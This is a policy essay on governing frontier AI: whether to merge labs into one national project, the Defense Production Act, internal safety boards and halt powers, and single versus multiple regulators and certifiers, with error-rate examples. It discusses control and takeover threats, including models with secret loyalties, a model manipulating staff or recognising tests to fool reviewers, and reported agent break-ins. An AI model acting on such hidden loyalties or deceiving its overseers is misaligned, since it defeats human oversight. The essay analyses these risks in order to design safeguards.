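In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains how these powers might create a single project without a formal takeover. The government would first order the best labs to work for it. It would then reserve so many advanced chips and data centres that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though other companies would still have the legal right to compete. She notes that it's disputed whether a president could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

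The act has several limits that would help a lab resist. The president can control the general market in a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in any other way without serious disruption. A company can also generally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Labs sell access to their models, but they don't normally sell the weights or control over their research. An official could therefore demand that a lab serve the Pentagon first, but would have a much weaker case for taking over the lab.

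The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. A formal takeover would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. The Cairo Review also raises unresolved questions about liability, intellectual property and antitrust.

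The Pentagon came close to testing the act in February 2026. Anthropic's $200 million contract barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to the timeline in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, news broke on 16 February that officials were considering invoking the act unless Anthropic dropped those limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

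The government first threatened to compel Anthropic and then refused to deal with it, and no court ruled on whether the act could force a lab to change its terms. More than 600 Google employees and 90 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. A merged project would have to keep people like them, and the government could not use a priority order to stop them from quitting.

### Safeguards inside the project

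Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a merger less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. She begins with an advantage of merging, which is that a single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying that a less careful American rival would overtake it.

Her central safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress. The board would approve or refuse each training run that crossed a new compute threshold, and each use of a finished model for research inside the project. It would judge whether the work was technically safe and leave military and diplomatic strategy to others. The Manhattan Project had only a weak version of this. In 1945, an Interim Committee advised the president on atomic energy, helped by four physicists who weren't full members and whose advice wasn't binding.

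The board could be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. That board has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. This arrangement offers less protection than it did when Congress devised it, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president might well be able to dismiss a member who voted to halt the project.

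A supermajority of the board would have to accept a safety case from the technical team before pretraining, post-training, internal use and any new access to systems or data. Decisions that the board could easily reverse, such as approving a new test, would need only a simple majority.

Something could go wrong between checkpoints, so any employee could also halt a run, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt a landing. The employee would go to one designated person, who would carry out the halt. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the project's internal auditors and risk monitors. A credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated person, since the data centres would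 have no outside connection. An employee working for a foreign government could abuse this power, but after an hour or so someone senior would have to agree to the halt.

The red lines would mark capabilities at which work must stop until the project had adequate protection. For example, the project might test whether a model could guide an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. Staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the red line. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a complete set of such thresholds or the tests for them.

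Separate red lines for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could speed up the work. Suppose 50 people can properly review the project's research at its normal pace. If AI researchers made the research 30 times faster, the project might need 1,500 reviewers to examine it as closely. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up so that human reviewers could keep up. An ambitious director would find this rule the hardest to accept, because faster research is one of the main reasons to build such systems.

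The government could protect a merged project from foreign spies in ways that private companies may be unable to manage alone. The project would still need plans for stolen weights, a military threat from an adversary, and an attempt by insiders to seize power with its models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that officials might respond to an internal coup with an emergency shutdown or military force. These measures would work against a rogue director, but not if the coup were led by a president who commanded the military.

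She also accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would be under great pressure to weaken the rules rather than pause.

### Would one project be safer than several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether to centralise Western AGI development by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. They compare the effects on four things, starting with the race among Western labs.

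A lab that fears its rivals may skimp on safety to release a model first, and a merger would remove those rivals. But teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate labs. Competition also gives labs reasons to expose each other's failures, publish safety research and sell safer products. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would reduce racing, though maybe not by much. Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, but Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI after Amodei proposed them.

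The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled all its chips, it might build AGI sooner and gain a longer lead, which would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American AI technology, or trying to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off their supply of chips. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Even with a longer lead, politicians who had promised to win the race might refuse to pause.

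The Cairo Review's account of how Beijing interprets American policy gives some reason to expect a strong Chinese reaction to a merger. Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values override national security, so they would be unlikely to see a merger of all the labs as a safety measure.

Security against theft may be the clearest argument for a merger. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so several labs together are no more secure than the weakest one. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and each has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A merged project would be safer if its chance of theft was below 49 percent, and it would have more money and government help.

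A merged project would be a more attractive target for theft, and might face serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it hired far more people than the separate labs had employed, it would also have more potential spies. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to try. The government could also require strong security at several labs without merging them.

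Their fourth comparison, which decides the matter for them, is about power. A merged project would control more resources than any separate lab and have no Western rival with the expertise to notice wrongdoing. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have only much weaker ones. And it would be closer to the government, because a president can pay far more attention to one project than to five.

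Someone inside the project could also give the models secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve a small group. Outside experts would be more likely to discover these if there were several labs. A government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. But the project would share its models only as long as the rules required it, because it would have no competitors forcing it to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make the project obey those rules once it became extremely powerful.

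They think centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stress that they are very unsure. In their view, a good version of either arrangement, a single project or several labs, would be better than a bad version of the other, so improving whichever one a country has matters more than choosing between them. They also deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier system costs $100 billion to train and the market brings in $250 billion, two labs could split the revenue and both make a profit.

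One good reply is that the world might need a slow, bureaucratic project. Hadshar and Davidson count slowness mainly as a way to lose ground to China, but extra months would also give researchers time to learn how to control the models. The Manhattan Project isn't evidence that a merger would speed up AI development, because there was hardly any private bomb research for it to absorb. Still, bureaucracy tends to delay everything, including safety research, so a rule that pauses only the most dangerous work would be a better way to gain time.

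Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances to build a dangerous system. If each of five independent labs had a 5 percent chance of producing a model that escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. The real gap is probably smaller, because labs use similar methods and are likely to make the same mistakes, and because a single project might train several models, each with its own risk.

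Another lab also adds a chance of success, because it might find a reliable way to control advanced models and share it with the others, or have a trustworthy model that could help contain a rival's bad one. That hope is reasonable while models are still fairly weak, but it is much less comforting if one uncontrolled model could do irreversible damage before anyone responded.

Much depends on how the danger of misaligned AI compares with the danger of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at under 10 percent, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent, and that a merger would greatly reduce it, could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship. But a central body could instead require approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable model, as Hadshar and Davidson themselves suggest, and leave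 the models with separate companies. This would also reduce the number of attempts, with less risk of dictatorship.

### Holding the models

An overseer can abuse any of the five powers, but only an owner has the models to use as he or she likes.

| Power | How a corrupt official could abuse it | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Leak a lab's secrets to a rival | The lab, which still controls its models |
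| Approve | Refuse a permit to a political opponent | The lab, by appealing |
| Stop | Keep a product off the market until the company offers a favour | The lab, by suing |
| Direct | Order a lab to build tools for the official's own purposes | The lab's managers and staff, by refusing or going public |
| Own | Use the models personally and in secret | People inside the project, if they notice |

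A corrupt director of a merged project could do more harm than a corrupt inspector, who would have official authority and a lot of confidential information. The director could have a million copies of the most capable model in the country. Those copies could search private messages for opponents, break into other institutions' computers or plan a military operation, without anyone outside the project seeing the instructions.

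Seizing power has usually required thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because they refused. An AI system that could do enough of their work would remove much of this protection. A model with secret loyalties might carry out orders that a human officer would disobey.

Private ownership creates some of the same danger, since the head of a lab could misuse its models too. But a private lab doesn't have an army, and the government can investigate it and arrest its executives. When the government plans something abusive, a lab can refuse to help, as Anthropic did over surveillance. The Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI announced an agreement the same evening, although it claimed to have kept the same two limits. But Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public. In a merged project, the official who wanted the surveillance and the official who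 controlled the model could work for the same department, and their argument could be classified.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower project that would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would have to give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Many companies would then have capable systems, and some could help detect abuse. The project and its director would still have each new model to themselves until the companies received something close to it.

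## Is one authority safer than several?

If the labs remain separate companies, a government still has to decide how many overseers to put above them. It could give all the powers it wants to use to one agency, or divide the work among federal offices, states and private examiners. People who want a single overseer usually cite competition first, because a lab that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals.

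### Who slows down first?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 lab employees published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but didn't call for a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main complaint was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

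Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs are equally advanced. If one slows down, the other gains by continuing, because it can take the slower lab's customers. If one continues, the other has to continue too or fall behind. Each lab therefore continues whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both slowed down. An overseer with power over both labs could order them to slow down together.

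Amodei signed the statement and went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He asked labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and accepted that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.

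A common limit doesn't necessarily need a common overseer, though, and the people who signed the July statement disagreed about this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, would rather have the labs design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. In September, the people who led the writing of three state AI laws also called on the labs to work together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on 30 November, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

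Without enforcement, each lab would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the labs probably need an authority over them. But several authorities enforcing the same limit could solve the problem as well as one, provided that none of them let a lab exceed it.

A single authority also has to want to slow the labs down. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If an agency that answered to Trump had held sole power over every American lab, it would presumably have let them all continue. If California had held similar power over the labs within its borders, it could have decided differently.

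### Pooling experts and evidence

The shortage of people who can examine a frontier model is a better argument for a single body. If a country had 60 such people and five labs, one agency could assign 12 examiners to each lab. If three bodies split the examiners evenly and each examined every lab, each body would have only four people per lab, fewer than the six METR employees who already seem too few for Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's plan similarly argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry that someone would have to build from scratch.

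But a single agency can also lose its experts all at once. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that a few months earlier the government had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, the federal testing office, and that senior officials had fired that person within days. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models, which would have left nobody examining the labs if every examiner in the country had worked at CAISI.

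A single body could also notice patterns across labs, such as Meta's and Google's break-ins involving the same testing partner. This is a good reason to collect incident reports in one place, but several authorities could read those reports and still make their own decisions.

The labs would have to trust whoever kept the register. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies will hesitate to share sensitive information if an aggressive regulator might use it against them, and that a neutral private body is better placed to hold it. That may be true of voluntary reports about near misses. It is less convincing for serious incidents, which a lab has reasons to hide from anyone, so labs would need a legal duty to report those to the register.

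### The easiest regulator

A company that answers to several authorities may be able to choose the most lenient. This matters less for deployment than for training. If Texas approves a model and the European Union refuses it, Europeans still get the protection their own regulator wanted. But to train a model, a lab needs only one country that has enough chips and allows the training, however strict the others are.

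The industry usually complains about conflicting rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law has to override state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes a debate where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of laws that make companies verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. This conflict is real, but it comes from online safety rules, and the state laws on frontier AI hardly conflict.

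The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than they appear. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill the White House opposed, wants states to keep control of issues like deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Amodei prefers a federal minimum that states can exceed, which would stop labs from escaping regulation by moving to a lenient state, but would not require every state to use the same regulator.

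### What older institutions suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses the history of other international regimes to examine whether AI needs one central organisation or can manage with many. The paper covers treaties and international bodies, so its lessons apply only loosely to a national agency.

They found that a central organisation tends to have more political power and to be more efficient, since governments don't have to send experts to a dozen separate meetings. Small and poor countries benefit most because they can't afford to attend them all. But a central organisation can also be slow and brittle. Trade talks show how size slows negotiations. In 1947, 23 countries finished their first round of tariff cuts in under a year, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven years and ended with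 over 120 participants.

A central body also has trouble being both strict and inclusive. If it sets demanding rules, the countries that most need them may refuse to join, and if it weakens the rules to attract those countries, membership commits them to less. The Baruch Plan set demanding rules and failed when the Soviet Union rejected it.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp were less certain about forum shopping, in which governments or campaigners take an issue to whichever body suits them best. In the 1990s, arms-control talks that required consensus failed to ban landmines, so a group of governments and campaigners negotiated a separate ban outside them, which governments began signing in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did. In the 1980s, rich countries had used the same tactic to move patent negotiations into trade talks, where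 they could threaten penalties. Having several institutions let both groups get around an obstacle, which was good or bad depending on whether one thinks the obstacle should have stopped them.

The paper concludes that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do a lot of good, but that being locked into a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Congress can rewrite an agency's powers much more easily than 120 governments can amend a treaty, so the danger of locking in a mistake is smaller with a domestic agency. But it still exists. For example, only Congress could lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold.

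Speed matters more for AI than it did for tariffs. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June opposing the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. California and New York passed their laws while Congress was still debating, so federal legislators had existing laws to copy.

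### Capture and political favours

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Ball explains in a 2025 paper that this doesn't require bribery. The companies know much more about a complicated technology than the regulator does, and officials who talk to them every week gradually come to see problems the way the companies do. The largest labs would have the most staff to send to these meetings and could shape safety rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

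In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts much of Amodei's warning about racing but objects to letting him decide the pace, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading lab might well preserve its lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, went further and accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Both criticisms are reasons to keep labs from writing the rules alone, though neither shows that the risks Amodei describes are unreal. Amodei himself has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

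Ball worries more about lobbying from outside the AI industry. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could all lose work to AI, and a single agency would give them one place to ask for restrictions. They might persuade it to require a licensed professional to check all legal or medical advice that a model produces. This is a serious objection to an agency with authority over everything AI does. It is weaker against an agency that could act only on catastrophic risks, because that agency could do little to protect these groups from competition.

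Dividing oversight among several bodies doesn't reliably prevent capture, because a large lab can afford to lobby five offices even if a start-up may struggle to lobby one. Still, an independent second body can reveal what a captured one has missed, and labs would find it harder to persuade both.

The government can misuse its power over the labs too. After the June directive against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI, Ball complained that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission for a release, knew what a lab had to do to get it. If there is no published standard, officials can refuse one company and approve another without having to explain the difference. Adding officials wouldn't solve this, because if three departments could each block a model, a lab might have to please all three.

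Better protection comes from rules about how an official uses the power, such as a public standard, written reasons and a quick court hearing. According to Parekh, this is why Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when using any power to block a model. It also helps if the overseer never possesses the models, because an official who can only stop a lab can't secretly use its most powerful system, as the head of a merged project could.

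### Competing certifiers

Ball proposes having several private regulators to address capture and slow government. In his paper, he asks why people who distrust monopolies in most of the economy accept one in regulation. He credits the basic idea to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

In Ball's 2025 plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier labs, with no limit on their number. Labs could choose whether to take part. A certifier would examine a participating lab's practices as a whole, including its internal models, and check that the lab met a high standard of care. In return, the lab would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on price, methods and technical standards, while the government supervised them.

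Ball justifies the legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. But he wouldn't protect a lab whose own model escaped from a test and began to defraud people, so OpenAI probably couldn't have used this defence for the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei disagrees with the protection itself, arguing that obeying AI regulations shouldn't shield a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care.

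The plan has some practical advantages. Private certifiers could pay high salaries, buy computing power quickly and use AI in their own audits, all of which government agencies find difficult. Ball's example is the Commerce Department's export-control office, which had outdated computers and too little money despite support from both parties. In his June article, he suggested that separate bodies might specialise in cyberattacks, biology and the internal use of AI for research. He also thought foreign governments might trust a private auditor more than an American agency. When he wrote this, he was about to join OpenAI, which he disclosed. The job is relevant because labs would find the system he recommends fairly comfortable.

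Labs would pay their own examiners, as they would with an industry-funded standards body, but here they could also choose the most lenient one. Ball's paper promises safeguards against a race to the bottom, but these would work only if the government were willing to withdraw a popular certifier's licence, even though every lab that used that certifier would then need to find another.

Another weakness is that certifiers would at first mostly check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that the labs are best placed to begin. He may be right, but if a framework omits a danger, every certifier that relies on it could miss it too.

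### Three reviewers, four results

A toy example with invented numbers shows why these details matter. Suppose one reviewer examines each new model before release, misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the safe ones. The government considers hiring two more reviewers who have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

If each reviewer has a veto, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But a safe model now needs three approvals, and the chance that at least one reviewer wrongly blocks it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent.

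If one approval is enough, the results reverse. All three reviewers have to catch a dangerous model to keep it off the market, so the chance of missing it rises from 10 percent with one reviewer to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent, with three. Safe models are rarely blocked, because all three reviewers would have to wrongly reject them.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that don't |
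|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Three independent reviewers, each with a veto | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three independent reviewers, one approval is enough | 27.1% | About 0.01% |
| Three reviewers who always make the same errors | 10% | 5% |

The same three people can therefore be a hundred times better than a single reviewer at catching dangerous models, or nearly three times worse. The rule for combining their decisions matters more than their number. A majority vote does better than a single reviewer in both columns but costs three times as much.

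A market of certifiers can accidentally become the worst arrangement, in which one approval is enough, if a lab that fails with one certifier can quietly try others. The government could prevent this by making every certifier record its refusals in a shared register and by letting a refusal stand until an official has reviewed it. It could also assign certifiers to labs at random, which would remove the reward for being lenient but also much of the competition that Ball wants.

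The bottom row of the table is probably closer to reality than the others. Reviewers may use the same tests, trust the same documents from the lab or have learned their methods from the same former colleagues. A model that can recognise a test might fool them all. Suppose the three reviewers reach a shared judgement in one case out of five and work independently in the rest. Even if each reviewer could veto a model, they would miss about 2.1 percent of dangerous models, compared with 0.1 percent if they always worked independently. This is still much better than one reviewer, but most of the remaining failures come from shared errors.

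In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving part of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators elsewhere relied heavily on that approval, so the plane had mostly been reviewed once, and their approvals added little protection. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, they acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the plane on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March, before the FAA followed on 13 March. Their passengers were therefore protected sooner than if they had waited for the FAA again.

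### Many inspectors, one stop order

A government can give some powers to one overseer and others to several. Under Amodei's November proposal, as Parekh describes it, government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, but only the government could block a release or a training run. This division also helps with Perrow's dilemma, because several groups close to the work could look for strange behaviour while one official had the authority to act quickly.

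Inspection is the part of oversight that benefits most from having several teams. A false alarm from an extra inspector would waste some staff time, but a missed danger could kill people, so any inspector should be able to send a warning to the official in charge. The teams should also do different work, because teams that repeat the same test would mostly repeat its mistakes. One team might attack the lab's security, another might read the records of internal use, and a third might test saved copies of the model with methods the lab hasn't seen.

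Approving a release is harder. Giving every inspector a veto would delay many safe models, and even a short delay is expensive. Ball points out that a lab earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A majority of inspectors could decide ordinary cases, and each inspector would have a veto only for dangers such as biological weapons, where a single mistake might be irreversible.

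Normally, only one authority in each country should be able to order a long halt. If Commerce, Homeland Security and California could all halt the same training run, each would add its own false alarms, and the lab might not know which of them could let it restart. A single official would also find it harder to blame someone else for a bad decision. But the reviewer example supports letting any inspector order a brief halt, as any sailor can on a carrier's deck.

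The official can still undo the benefit of having many inspectors. Suppose three independent inspectors, each as good as the reviewers above, can each raise an alarm, and the official then dismisses 10 percent of justified alarms. The inspectors together miss only 0.1 percent of dangerous models, but about 10.1 percent get through. Almost all of those get through because of the official, so a fourth inspector would make practically no difference.

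A better default would require the lab to keep the work stopped after an alarm until the official cleared it in writing, with reasons that the inspectors and a congressional committee could read. If most of the inspectors still disagreed, the rules could also require a second official or a court to confirm the decision before work resumed. The official could then order a long halt but couldn't end a serious one alone.
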